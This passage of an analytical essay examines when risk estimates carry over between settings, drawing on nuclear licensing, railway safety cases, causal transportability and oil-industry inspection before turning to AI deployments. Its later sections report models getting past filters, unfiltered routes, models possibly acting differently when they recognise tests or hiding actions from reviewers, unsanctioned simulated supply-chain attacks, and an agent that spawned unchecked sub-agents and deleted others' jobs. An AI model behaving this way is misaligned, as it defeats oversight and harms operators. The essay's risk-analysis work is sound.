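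The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (1989) rejected generic treatment of nuclear accident risk. In 1983 the Supreme Court had accepted a generic finding about nuclear waste, but that finding assumed that every plant's waste would go to a common repository, so its effects wouldn't depend on which plant had produced it. The Third Circuit judges reasoned that accident risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, so two identical plants have different risks if more people live near one of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff expected about seven million people to live within fifty miles of the Limerick plant by 2000.

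The judges also found that the NRC hadn't done the analysis that a generic finding requires. The NRC could exclude an issue from individual licensing decisions only if the issue could not affect them. But in its policy statement, it reached no conclusion about the cost or effectiveness of any design change, and it acknowledged that severe accidents were more likely at some plants than at others. Because the statement was not a binding rule, the NRC also had to defend the policy each time it applied it, as if the statement had never been issued. The NRC had instead refused to discuss the merits.

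As a fallback, the NRC's lawyers argued that severe accidents were too "remote and speculative" to need consideration. The court replied that the NRC itself had never reached that conclusion in the case. A finding that the risk was negligible would also have been generic, and it would have needed support.

The group did less well on sabotage. The staff had left it out of the Limerick risk estimate because they thought no available method could quantify it, and the court disagreed with the group's claim that this omission rested only on policy statements. Anyone who reused the estimate would therefore have had a figure that excluded deliberate attacks for a legitimate reason, without an estimate of how much risk that left out.

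After the ruling, NRC staff evaluated design changes specifically for Limerick and reported no significant new information relevant to the plant's licence. This plant-specific analysis apparently confirmed what the NRC had assumed, although nobody could have known that beforehand.

In 2024 the NRC moved severe accidents into Category 1 for licence renewal. It now rates their probability-weighted consequences as small for all plants and considers further cost-effective major improvements unlikely. However, a footnote to the table still requires a plant's owner to analyse ways to reduce severe accidents if nobody has ever done so for that plant. The generic finding thus depends on many earlier plant-specific studies, so an AI developer with no record of deployment studies can't rely on a generic finding in the same way.

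### The missing repository

Spent nuclear fuel is dangerous for thousands of years, and the United States has no permanent repository for it. In 2010 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission nevertheless adopted generic findings that a repository would be available "when necessary" and that plants could safely store the fuel for at least 60 years after their licences expired. These findings applied to every future reactor licence, and nobody could contest them in an individual case.

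Four states, an Indian community and several environmental groups sued, and the court struck the findings down in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Sentelle, 2012). The judges accepted that a generic analysis could cover risks "essentially common to all plants" if it was thorough, but this one was not, because the NRC had never examined what would happen if no repository opened. The NRC had "reasonable assurance" that one would open, but that is much weaker than showing that failure is a remote possibility. An older NRC table of fuel-cycle effects couldn't fill the gap, because the NRC had assumed a repository there too.

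An example with invented numbers shows why the omission matters. Suppose a repository has an 80 per cent chance of opening in time, and the environmental harm is 1 unit if it does and 100 units if it doesn't. The expected harm is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.8 units, but an analyst who considers only the more likely outcome, that the repository opens in time, would report 1. In effect, the generic finding's condition of use was that a repository would open, and no plant owner could show that this would happen or help make it happen.

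The court found similar faults in the analysis of storage at the plants. The NRC had not properly examined the risk of future leaks from the fuel pools, and it had estimated the probability of pool fires without examining their consequences.

The NRC responded with a full generic environmental impact statement, which its opponents also challenged. They argued that the NRC should have used deliberately pessimistic assumptions because the accident data came from only two sites. One was Surry in Virginia, with 300 people per square mile nearby, and the other was near Lake Michigan, with 860. The D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016) upheld the statement anyway. The judges conceded that the analysis was not strictly "bounding", since the population data reached only the 90th percentile of density and the earthquake data covered about 70 per cent of reactor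 sites. In 2012 the court had described generic analysis as particularly appropriate when it uses bounding assumptions and lets people raise differences between sites, but it had not required either.

In both this decision and Limerick, the judges were deciding whether the NRC had reasoned carefully enough, and courts defer heavily to an agency's technical judgement. In 1989 the NRC had ignored the added risk of a densely populated site, but by 2014 it had at least estimated that risk for most sites. The two decisions are hard to reconcile as statements about risk, because population affects the consequences in both cases. An engineer at a site in the most densely populated tenth still couldn't use the NRC's figure as an upper limit, even if it was legally sound.

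### Second renewals

In February 2022 the NRC's commissioners found that their staff had applied a generic finding too broadly. A plant's first renewal extends its operation from 40 years to 60, and a second extends it to 80. The staff had relied on the 2013 generic statement for both. In orders that covered Turkey Point in Florida and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, among other cases, the commissioners held that the staff could not rely on the statement exclusively for second renewals because it did not cover them. They therefore found the environmental review of years 60 to 80 inadequate.

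The NRC's rule for owners' environmental reports referred only to an "initial" renewal. In 2021 the staff proposed deleting that word and making matching changes elsewhere. The commissioners rejected the plan and asked for one that fully accounted for a second term. The staff then re-examined all 78 issues on the old list, using experience from completed reviews, and the NRC published the revised statement in August 2024.

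Many of the effects kept their rating of "small", so the old findings may well have been true of second renewals. But the staff were wrong to apply them before anyone had checked. The NRC now says in the table's introduction that the table covers only first and second renewals, at plants that held a licence or a construction permit by 30 June 1995.

### Site and plant envelopes

Licence renewal concerns existing plants, but for new reactors, regulators may have to make a finding before anyone has chosen a design or a site. The NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for Licensing of New Nuclear Reactors* (2026) handles this with two sets of limits. The plant parameter envelope covers features such as building height, water use and noise. The site parameter envelope covers the surroundings, including the size of nearby water bodies and the regional population. Of 119 environmental issues,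 100 are in Category 1, but an applicant can use the generic finding for each of these only by showing that its plant and site are within the relevant limits.

An applicant that exceeds a limit loses only the generic findings that depend on that limit. If a reactor would use more water than the limit allows, the applicant has to analyse the effects on water but can still rely on the generic finding about noise. The NRC expects its generic approach to save up to $37.7 million over 45 applications, or about $840,000 each.

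The NRC originally planned to offer these findings only to "advanced" reactors. In 2024 the commissioners opened them to any new reactor within the limits. This was an improvement, because the word "advanced" is a poor guide to how much water a reactor uses. Labels such as "chatbot" and "frontier model" have the same defect when used to describe a class.

Engineers also use site limits for safety. Since 1989, a company has been able to have a standard reactor design approved before anyone chooses a site. The designers assume a range of site conditions, including earthquakes, floods, wind and temperature, and a utility that wants to build the reactor must show that its site falls within that range. If the approval covers ground shaking of up to 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, a site where the utility has to plan for 0.2 g qualifies. At 0.35 g, the utility has to show that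 the structures and equipment can withstand the extra shaking, or strengthen them, but it doesn't have to re-examine parts of the design that shaking can't affect.

On 7 July, the NRC proposed what the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls its most significant overhaul of environmental reviews in decades. According to the National Law Review, the proposal would extend "categorical exclusions" to licence renewals and to sites within the two envelopes. Projects with such an exclusion normally need no environmental statement, so nobody would write the plant-specific analysis that the statement now contains. Opponents will probably argue that the NRC hasn't justified this for whole categories of projects, which was also the problem at Limerick. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* explains that the executive order behind the changes requires final rules within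 18 months of 23 May 2025, so the deadline is in late November 2026.

### Railway safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition that requires safety "for a given application in a given operating environment". Taken literally, this could mean writing a new safety case from scratch for every site. EN 50129, the European standard for electronic railway signalling, avoids that by dividing the work among three kinds of safety case.

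| Safety case | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic product | A device, wherever a railway uses it | A counter that detects train wheels entering and leaving a section of track |
| Generic application | A type of use | A level-crossing system that uses such counters |
| Specific application | One installation | The crossing on a particular road |

Each safety case can contain conditions for whoever uses it. The manufacturer of the wheel counter might require staff to confirm that the track is empty before they reset it. Because the manufacturer's safety case relies on that condition, the designer of the level-crossing system must either satisfy it or pass it on. If the product comes with 12 conditions, and the designer satisfies seven and adds four, the railway that installs the crossing has nine to deal with. It might satisfy the reset condition by training its signallers.

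The same division would suit AI. A developer could write the case for a model, a software vendor could write one for maintenance agents in general, and the electricity company could write one for its own installation. If the developer's argument relied on a filter that the vendor had removed, the vendor would have to tell the company.

Feakins and colleagues think that current work on safety cases for frontier AI falls short of this tradition. Much of it is meant to justify releasing a finished model, mainly with tests, whereas safety engineers maintain a case from early design until they retire the system. This matters for conditions of use because the electricity company could meet every condition on the first day, then stop meeting one a week later by giving the agent a new password.

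They also object to turning safety arguments into fixed standards, since a safety case is supposed to fit its context and change over time. Their objection applies to any list of conditions that users tick without understanding. But the electricity company would struggle to write a full argument about a model it didn't build. It could check a short list if the developer explains what each condition is meant to prevent.

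### Conditions for an AI model

Suppose the developer of the electricity company's model publishes a finding that, if four conditions are met, any one deployment has at most a 0.00003 probability per year of causing a regional blackout.

| Subject | Condition | Evidence from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model can search manuals and draft text, but can't run commands | The permissions on the model's account |
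| Network access | The model can reach only a named list of internal servers | Firewall settings and attempted connections to other addresses |
| Monitoring | The company logs all activity, and staff respond to alerts within an hour | The logs, and drills with planted alerts |
| User group | Only named employees, at most 500, can use the model | The list of accounts |

The company's chat window for staff could meet all four conditions. The overnight maintenance agent fails the tools condition because it has a command line, and it also fails the monitoring condition if nobody is awake to respond. The company therefore needs its own analysis of the blackout risk. The company might still be able to use a separate finding about help with biological weapons, if that finding depends only on the filter and the user group.

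The scheme looks much like the NRC's, but it is harder to write a complete set of conditions. A reactor that stays under its water limit still uses the water in the same way, but a permission for an AI model can have uses that its name doesn't suggest. The company might approve a spreadsheet program as a drafting tool, then find that the model can run commands through the spreadsheet's macros. If it gives the model email, the model can ask a technician to run a command, and the technician may do it. In both cases the company has met the condition as written but no longer has the protection the condition was meant to provide.

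Permissions can also be much more dangerous together than apart. A model that can only read a file of passwords, or only send instructions to a substation, may do little harm, but a model that can do both could cut off the power. Twenty permissions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the developer can't test them all in every company's software, so it can't assume that two permissions that each double the risk will together multiply it by four. This makes it very hard to defend 30 as the largest local factor. Unlike the effects of the filter and the reviewer, the rate at which a model with new permissions will attempt something destructive has no obvious upper limit.

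The developer could try to close the gaps with a broad condition, such as "the model has no means of causing a blackout". This would cover the macros, the email and the passwords, but to show that the condition holds, the company would have to do the analysis that the generic finding was supposed to make unnecessary. A short list of checkable conditions may come close to covering every route to a blackout for a model that can only exchange text with a few employees, but it won't for an agent that can write its own programs.

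Some conditions will be missing because nobody knew they mattered. Suppose the developer tested the model on tasks of up to two hours and set no limit on task length. The maintenance agent works for ten hours a night and may do things late in a long task that it never did in a short one. If the company relied on the developer's finding, it would repeat the mistake the NRC's staff made with second renewals. It would also be less likely to notice, since the staff at least knew how long the plants had been running.

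The NRC gave three reasons for expecting generic findings to work for licence renewal. Experience had made the effects of operating plants well understood, renewed plants would stay within the range of that experience, and the environment around them changed slowly and predictably. AI developers can't make these claims about agents with new tools. The NRC's ten-year interval between reviews would also be far too long for AI, so a finding should apply to one version of the model and lapse when the developer changes it.

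AI customers would also need a stronger version of the exception for new and significant information. A reactor owner reports what it knows when it applies for a renewal. But if one AI customer discovers that the model can get around a firewall through a software update service, every other customer that relies on the finding needs to know immediately. The developer would need a way to collect such reports and suspend the finding, and customers would need a duty to look for problems as well as report them.

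The easiest conditions to defend are those that hold whatever the model can do. The electricity company could put the controls for its circuit breakers on a separate system, unconnected to the model or the repair software, and require an engineer to turn a physical key before anyone can operate them remotely. An inspector could check the wiring and the key. The agent might still order the wrong parts or send a crew to the wrong substation, and a crew working from false instructions could cause a blackout, so the company would have to analyse that risk itself.

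## Which parts of an estimate carry over to a new setting

The electricity company's overnight agent doesn't meet two of the developer's four conditions, so the company can't rely on the developer's finding, but it can still use some of the work behind that finding. For example, the developer may have measured how often the model can break into a test network, and those measurements are still correct when the company gives the model a command line. The company needs to know which measurements it can keep and which it must replace with its own.

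Computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a formal method for deciding which parts of an estimate carry over to a new setting, a problem they named transportability. *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (2011) introduced the diagrams that the method uses, and *External Validity* (2014) gave simple rules for reading them. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers usually list "threats" to a transfer and rarely state the assumptions that would permit it, partly because listing threats looks prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism. A developer who warns that "results may not apply to other deployments" has listed a threat but still doesn't know what to check.

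### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim's main example is a randomised trial of a treatment in Los Angeles. The researchers know the treatment's effect in each age group and want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only difference that matters, they can weight the Los Angeles results by the ages of New Yorkers:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

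Here y is the outcome, x the treatment and z an age group. P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York, and do(x) means that the experimenters assign the treatment instead of observing people who chose it. The first term on the right is the probability of the outcome among treated people in a given age group in the trial. The second is the share of New Yorkers in that age group. Multiplying the two for each age group and adding up the results gives the probability of the outcome if everyone in New York had the treatment.

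The formula is valid only under an assumption, which the researchers can show in a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects. They add a marker pointing to each variable whose mechanism might differ between the cities. Here they mark age but not the outcome, so they are assuming that, among treated people of the same age, the city makes no difference to the outcome. They therefore need new data from New York only on the age distribution. If they had no reason to think that the cities share any mechanism, they would have to mark every variable, and the Los Angeles trial would be no help.

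The same calculation works for an AI model. Suppose a developer recruits people to try to break into a test network with the model's help. Novices succeed in 0.1 per cent of attempts and experts in 2 per cent. Experts make 5 per cent of the attempts in the trial, but they would make 50 per cent of the attempts by customers of a security firm that wants to offer the model.

| Population | Contribution of novices | Contribution of experts | Overall success rate |
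|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's trial, 5% expert | 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.095% | 0.05 × 2% = 0.1% | 0.195% |
| Firm's customers, 50% expert | 0.5 × 0.1% = 0.05% | 0.5 × 2% = 1% | 1.05% |

The success rate is about five times as high for the same model. The firm can calculate this without repeating the trial, because the only new fact it needs is the share of attempts that experts make.

The share of experts has to be the share among customers who already have the model. If a year of practice with it turns many novices into experts, the share from before the release is too low. Pearl and Bareinboim use different weights for a factor that the treatment changes.

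### Differences that nobody measured

Now suppose a filter was on throughout the developer's trial, and the security firm plans to switch it off. The filter stopped nine out of ten novice break-ins that would otherwise have succeeded, but only half of those by experts, who knew how to reword a blocked request. Without the filter, novices succeed in 1 per cent of attempts and experts in 4 per cent. The true rate among the firm's customers is therefore 2.5 per cent, but the formula still gives 1.05 per cent.

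The diagram should have had a marker pointing to the outcome, because people of equal skill succeed at different rates in the two settings. The firm could try to fix the calculation by adding the filter as a variable alongside skill. But it would then need the success rates of novices and experts without the filter, and the trial included no such cases, so someone would have to run new tests.

An estimate can also mislead if it uses a proxy for the real cause. Suppose the developer recorded whether each participant had a computer science degree, but not their skill. In the trial, 60 per cent of participants with degrees were experts, and this group succeeded in 1.24 per cent of attempts. If only 10 per cent of the firm's customers with degrees are experts, their rate will be 0.29 per cent. The rate for people with degrees doesn't carry over, even though the model helps experts and novices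 as much as before.

*Transportability of Causal Effects* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gives a procedure for deciding whether a transfer is possible under a given diagram, but the procedure doesn't test whether the diagram is right. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that the analyst must know enough to say, at least roughly, where the two populations may differ. If nobody thought of the filter, the diagram looks the same as it would if the analyst had checked that both settings had it.

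### Multipliers in the oil industry

Engineers often use a simpler method and multiply a generic figure by a correction for each local difference. Oil refineries and chemical plants do this under the American Petroleum Institute's *Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (2025), usually called API 581, which helps them decide which pressure vessels, pipes and tanks to inspect. The yearly probability that a piece of equipment leaks or ruptures is

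probability of failure = generic failure frequency × damage factor × management factor

The generic frequency comes from industry data and depends on the type of equipment. The damage factor accounts for corrosion and cracking in the particular item and changes over time. The management factor is based on an evaluation of how well the whole site is run. Either factor raises the estimate if it is above 1 and lowers it if below 1.

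Tukenmez and Akinbingol (2022), in *Effect of Equipment Component Generic Frequency Data on Probability of Failure Calculations*, applied the formula to a steel drum from 1972 that holds propane and butane and loses 0.29 millimetres of wall a year. Using API 581's generic frequency for a drum, 0.0000306 a year, and the site's management factor of 0.5, they calculated a probability of failure of 0.00105 a year for 2018, which implies a damage factor of about 68.

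Tukenmez and Akinbingol then kept both factors and took the generic frequency from other sources. The result was 0.0018 a year using figures from Britain's safety regulator, 0.012 using those from an association of oil and gas producers, and 0.026 using those from DNV, a firm whose leak data the industry often uses. Across all four sources, the highest result for the same drum is about 25 times the lowest. They conclude that software should let engineers enter frequencies from sources other than API 581. That would help a plant with its own good records, but a plant without them would still have to choose among four published figures.

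API 581 also lists the same total frequency, 0.0000306, for pumps, compressors, heat exchangers and reactors. Separate records for such different machines would be unlikely to agree to three digits, so the figure looks more like a common starting point than an average measured for each type. *Sunsetting API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Semi-Quantitative Methodology* (Kaley, 2025) reports that oil and chemical companies began reviewing and extending an earlier DNV method in 1993. They settled for simplified estimates because they thought a fully quantitative method was beyond the computers of the time, which would fit with a shared starting figure. Kaley, who has served on API committees, credits risk-based inspection with greatly reducing leaks, but she now recommends replacing API 581 with a fully quantitative method.

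Multiplying the factors assumes that each has the same proportional effect whatever the others are. In the filter example, switching the filter off would have raised the success rate in the developer's trial from 0.195 to 1.15 per cent, a factor of 5.9. If the security firm multiplied its own rate of 1.05 per cent by 5.9, it would get 6.2 per cent, but the true rate is 2.5 per cent. The estimate is too high because the multiplier came from a population of mostly novices, whom the filter affected more.

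The generic frequency must also describe equipment for which every factor equals 1. Suppose half the vessels in an industry's records are sound and half are so corroded that they fail 99 times as often. The industry average is then 50 times a sound vessel's failure frequency. An engineer who multiplies that average by 99 for a corroded vessel counts corrosion twice, and the estimate is 50 times too high.

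An error in the generic frequency matters less when an engineer only has to choose which of two drums to inspect first, because the same figure applies to both. Plants can also correct a generic rate with their own records. In *An Approach to Update the Failure Rates of Safety Barriers*, Lee, Khakzad and colleagues (2022) did this for a relief valve at an ammonia plant, and the estimate fell by about a third.

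### Opower's first ten sites

There have been too few catastrophes to test a method for transferring estimates to new settings. Allcott (2015) tested one in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, using a programme with an unusually large number of trials. Opower, an American company, sends households letters that compare their energy use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. By February 2013 it had run 111 randomised trials with 58 electricity companies and 8.6 million households.

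In the first ten trials, the letters reduced electricity use by 1.7 per cent on average. Allcott used detailed data on about 508,000 households from these trials to predict the results of the next 101. He adjusted for the household characteristics that had changed the letters' effect, such as electric heating, swimming pools and home size. One of his two methods reweighted the early households to resemble the later ones, much as the transport formula does.

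The later trials saved only 1.26 per cent on average. The reweighting method overpredicted this by 0.41 percentage points and the other method by 0.66. In a nationwide programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. If Allcott had used the first ten trials' average as the prediction, it would have been about as accurate as the reweighting method.

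The less accurate method did worse partly because of electric heating. About 12 per cent of households in the early trials and 36 per cent in the later ones had electric heating, and those households saved about one percentage point more than others. Adjusting for this raised the prediction by about 0.24 points, but other differences between the sites made the actual savings lower.

Allcott traced the gap to how sites joined the programme. Electricity companies started with the households that used the most electricity, then expanded to households that saved less. Environmentalist areas adopted the programme earlier, and people there responded more strongly. Profit-making companies tended to join later, and their customers saved less. Starting with the most promising households was sensible for the companies, but it meant that the early results did not predict the later ones well.

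Medical trials can have the same problem. Allcott describes two large trials of carotid artery surgery that accepted only experienced surgeons with low death rates. After the trials reported good results, use of the operation nearly doubled, and other researchers found that patients died more often at hospitals outside the trials. Similarly, if an AI developer first gives a new agent to companies with strong security teams, the agent's early record will probably look better than its later one. The early record could instead look worse if those companies give the agent its most dangerous work.

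Allcott found that randomised trials at other sites predicted a site's savings better than non-randomised comparisons at the site itself, so local data isn't always the better guide. An electricity company with a few weeks of patchy logs may likewise do better starting from a developer's careful tests, as long as it looks for differences in its own setting that the tests didn't cover.

### Six factors in an AI estimate

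To apply these methods to an AI catastrophe, analysts first have to break the estimate into parts. Cybersecurity analysts already use a framework called FAIR, which divides risk into how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be. Jackson and colleagues point out that such frameworks were designed for human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and don't treat an AI system as an attacker in its own right. For an agent, it helps to separate six factors:

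expected harm per year = uses × access × propensity × capability × safeguard failure × exposed targets

| Factor | Meaning for the electricity company | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | Tasks the agent performs in a year | Setting |
| Access and permissions | Share of tasks in which it can reach something dangerous | Setting |
| Propensity | Probability that it attempts something destructive when it can | Both |
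| Capability | Probability that the attempt would work if no safeguard stopped it | Mostly the model |
| Safeguards | Probability that they all fail to stop it | Both |
| Exposed targets | Number of substations that a successful attempt would shut down | Setting |

Estimates of a model's capability carry over best. A model that can find a flaw in a program during a test can probably find the same flaw when an electricity company runs that program. But better tools can make the same model more capable, so a test with few tools shows something closer to the least the model can do than the most. The harm also depends on the company's defences and equipment, since a command that shuts down an old substation may do nothing to a new one. The company can reuse the developer's evidence about the model's skills, but it has to check what those skills could do to its own equipment.

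Safeguards differ in whether they carry over to a new setting. Training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests stays with the model unless someone retrains it, although its effectiveness may vary with the requests. A filter carries over only if the company deploying the model uses the same one, and human reviewers and alarms depend entirely on the deployment site. If a developer publishes one figure for "risk after safeguards", that figure combines the effects of safeguards that the company keeps with the effects of those it loses.

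The company can look up access, the number of uses and the exposed targets in its own records and network plans. A developer can't know these in advance, so it can only assume values, and it should publish those values so that customers can substitute their own.

A customer who knows only the average probability of a disaster per use can multiply it by the number of uses to get the expected number of disasters, but can't work out the probability of at least one. Suppose the average is one in a million and the model has a million uses a year, so the expected number is one. If the uses are independent, the probability of at least one disaster in the year is 63 per cent. Now suppose instead there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has a hidden flaw, which would cause a disaster once in 10,000 uses. The expected number is still one, but the probability of at least one disaster is about 1 per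 cent, and if the flaw exists there will be about 100 disasters that year.

### Propensity

Propensity is the hardest factor to transfer because analysts can observe a model's tendencies only in particular situations. Mythos 5's actions against real organisations during a British government test are evidence about its propensity, but they don't show how often it would attempt the same thing at a hospital or power company.

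Propensity is arguably part of the model, because every customer of the same version runs the same trained program, and developers train it to behave consistently. If a developer has tried thousands of varied tasks and found similar rates of misbehaviour in all of them, a customer with ordinary tasks can expect similar rates. The argument is weaker for a catastrophe, which may depend on a situation that occurs once in a million tasks and never occurred in the tests.

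The transport formula can help if the developer knows which situations matter. In its event tree, the electricity company assumed 0.1 destructive commands a year, which corresponds to 10,000 tasks a year at a rate of one such command per 100,000 tasks. Suppose the developer's tests show that this rate averages one destructive command per 200,000 ordinary tasks and one per 2,000 tasks in which a safety check blocks the model's work.

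| Setting | Tasks blocked by a safety check | Destructive commands per 100,000 tasks | Expected per year in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests | 1% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Electricity company | 20% | 10.4 | 1.04 |

The company's estimate is ten times higher because its old repair software often blocks the agent. The company could work this out by counting blocked tasks in its logs, without waiting for a destructive command.

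Reweighting can't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The model might have recognised any of the cases in the developer's data as a test, but the company needs the rate for real work. Allcott's external overlap condition rules out this problem by requiring that cases of each relevant type have some chance of appearing in the sample as well as in the target population. Adding more tests that the model can recognise wouldn't meet that condition. The developer would need tests that the model can't distinguish from real work, or records from monitored deployments.

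Propensity also depends on the other factors, so the company can't change one factor and assume the rest stay the same. Giving the model a command line changes access, and may also change what the model tries to do, because a destructive shortcut is now available. If the model deliberately hides its actions, it may wait until the reviewer is busy. The reviewer's average miss rate would then understate how often the reviewer misses the attempts that matter most.

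The company could avoid estimating propensity by assuming the worst case, in which the agent issues a destructive command in every task. With 10,000 tasks a year and a filter that misses one such command in a hundred, 100 would get through each year. No plausible improvement in the filter would reduce that to an acceptable number, so a company that can't justify assuming a lower propensity would have to remove the agent's access to the breakers.

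## How AI risk differs between deployment settings

The electricity company knows which factors to check, but not how much each can vary in practice. The best evidence, most of it from 2026, comes from models run under different conditions and shows large differences in their behavior. None of these cases was a catastrophe, so any claim that one setting carries more catastrophic risk than another is an inference from lesser events.

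### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra filters for cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without the relevant filters, and only vetted partners can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both, so comparing them is close to an experiment that changes only the safeguards.

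The cyber filter has two stages. A detector reads the model's internal activity and passes suspicious conversations to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block them. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so comparing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 gives a rough idea of the filter's effect.

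| Test | Mythos 5 without filters | Opus 4.8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into a working attack | 88.4% | 8.8% | 10 |
| Share of attack milestones reached against part of the Chrome browser | 78% | 40% | 2 |
| Find a new flaw in open-source software and gain some control through it | 32.4% | 18.2% | 1.8 |
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 1.1 |

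The filter reduces performance by a factor of ten on one task and barely reduces it on another, so no single multiplier like those oil engineers use would describe its effect. Even the 88.4 per cent figure comes from a test that left out some of Firefox's own defences.

Anthropic published no cyber scores for Fable 5 itself. It inferred them from how consistently the filter flagged attempts, such as 407 of 410 in the Chrome test. But the filter took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, and the stronger model had already done some of the work by then.

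The inference also depends on users failing to get past the filter. Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent of a set of cyber tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. In a public contest against a similar filter, about 100,000 attempts produced two successes, both on simpler tasks. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had more success, getting answers to single harmful questions within hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get through several steps of an attack, though not reliably a complete one. AISI's result is a better guide for a company worried about skilled attackers, because the contest's participants couldn't fully automate their attempts.

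Results also depended on the target's defences. Mythos 5 took over one of AISI's simulated company networks in six of ten attempts. No model has completed a similar network with antivirus software and a few other basic protections, although Mythos 5 often reached step 21 of 23. Of the three simulations, AISI's industrial control system is the closest to the electricity company's equipment. Mythos 5 didn't complete it, while an earlier model, Mythos Preview, did so in three of ten attempts. AISI drew no strong conclusion from this failure about Mythos 5's ability to attack industrial equipment. None of the networks had human defenders, so the company can't treat any of these results as the chance that an attack on its own network would succeed.

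### AISI's September simulation

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned activity of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

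Neither figure is a rate for the public product. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra and switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, and a security simulation has little in common with a typical customer's task. If one customer task in 10,000 offers an opening like the simulated one, and filters stop 95 per cent of the resulting attacks, the rate would be 0.292 × 0.0001 × 0.05, or about one attack in 700,000 tasks. If one task in 100 offers such an opening and there are no filters, the rate would be about one in 340. The two results differ by a factor of 2,000, even though both start from AISI's 29.2 per cent.

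The ratio between the models, about 4.6, may not be any safer to transfer than either percentage. OpenAI reports that in its own alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be right, because a model can break rules less often in general but more often in one kind of situation. The electricity company would have to know which tests its night work resembles before it could say which model is safer for it. OpenAI added, six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

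### Traffic outside the filter

Anthropic removed Mythos 5's filters on purpose, but in August it disclosed an accidental gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and the recording of flagged conversations, so these platforms would have produced no alerts even if someone had asked for something dangerous.

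Anthropic later had an AI model read every message that people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk: 757 from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety tests, and 62 others. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 of the tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either peaceful or harmful purposes.

The search was reassuring, but Anthropic still raised its February rating to "low" because it had not considered these platforms in that assessment. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors couldn't have screened out people seeking known types of weapon. Anthropic also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other similar gaps exist. The new rating is therefore a judgement about what could have happened, or might still be happening elsewhere.

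A simple formula shows why coverage deserves a separate estimate. If c is the share of dangerous requests that pass through a filter and m is the share of those that the filter misses, then

fraction not stopped = c × m + (1 − c)

| Share of dangerous requests that reach the filter | Fraction not stopped, if the filter misses 1% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 90% | 11% |

Testing the filter measures m but not c. The share of all traffic that passes through the filter is a poor substitute for c, because people with dangerous requests have a reason to look for an unfiltered route. In a separate failure, a few contractors gained unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview. For about two weeks of that period, Mythos Preview ran without biological filters that block requests.

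The electricity company could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If its repair software contacts the model through a route that the developer's filter doesn't cover, the filter's published miss rate of 1 per cent doesn't apply to the software's use on the night shift.

### Use inside and outside Anthropic

Anthropic also separates its own use of a model from use by others when it estimates misalignment risk. Of the eight risk pathways in the August report, six concern Anthropic's own work, such as safety research or the training of later models. The other two concern a model that undermines research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the same eight in its review of an earlier report.

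In April, Anthropic left both external pathways out of its risk estimate for Mythos Preview because the model wasn't generally available. It restored them in June when it released Fable 5. The decision about access changed what the estimate covered, even though Anthropic considered the models similar in most respects relevant to alignment.

The arguments for low risk differ between the settings too:

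| Factor | Inside Anthropic | At other developers and governments |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The model could attempt most of the harmful actions considered | Anthropic's terms forbid rivals to use it for building frontier models, and Anthropic expects governments to limit its permissions |
| Monitoring | Automated monitors check much of the agents' work | Anthropic sees much less and relies partly on users noticing |
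| Propensity | Extensive tests and months of internal use | A few "very lightweight assessments", which suggested no important change |

External use seems safer on access but worse on monitoring, so it isn't clear which setting is riskier. An electricity company fits neither column, because its agent may have broader permissions than a government ministry would allow and less monitoring than Anthropic has.

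Anthropic's internal monitoring has gaps. According to thezvi's account of the August report, one employee's AI use was outside the monitoring system, and that employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent could start further agents, which ran without the usual permission checks. Staff found out because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. The argument from monitoring didn't apply to that employee's work, even though it took place inside Anthropic.

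### Harm during testing

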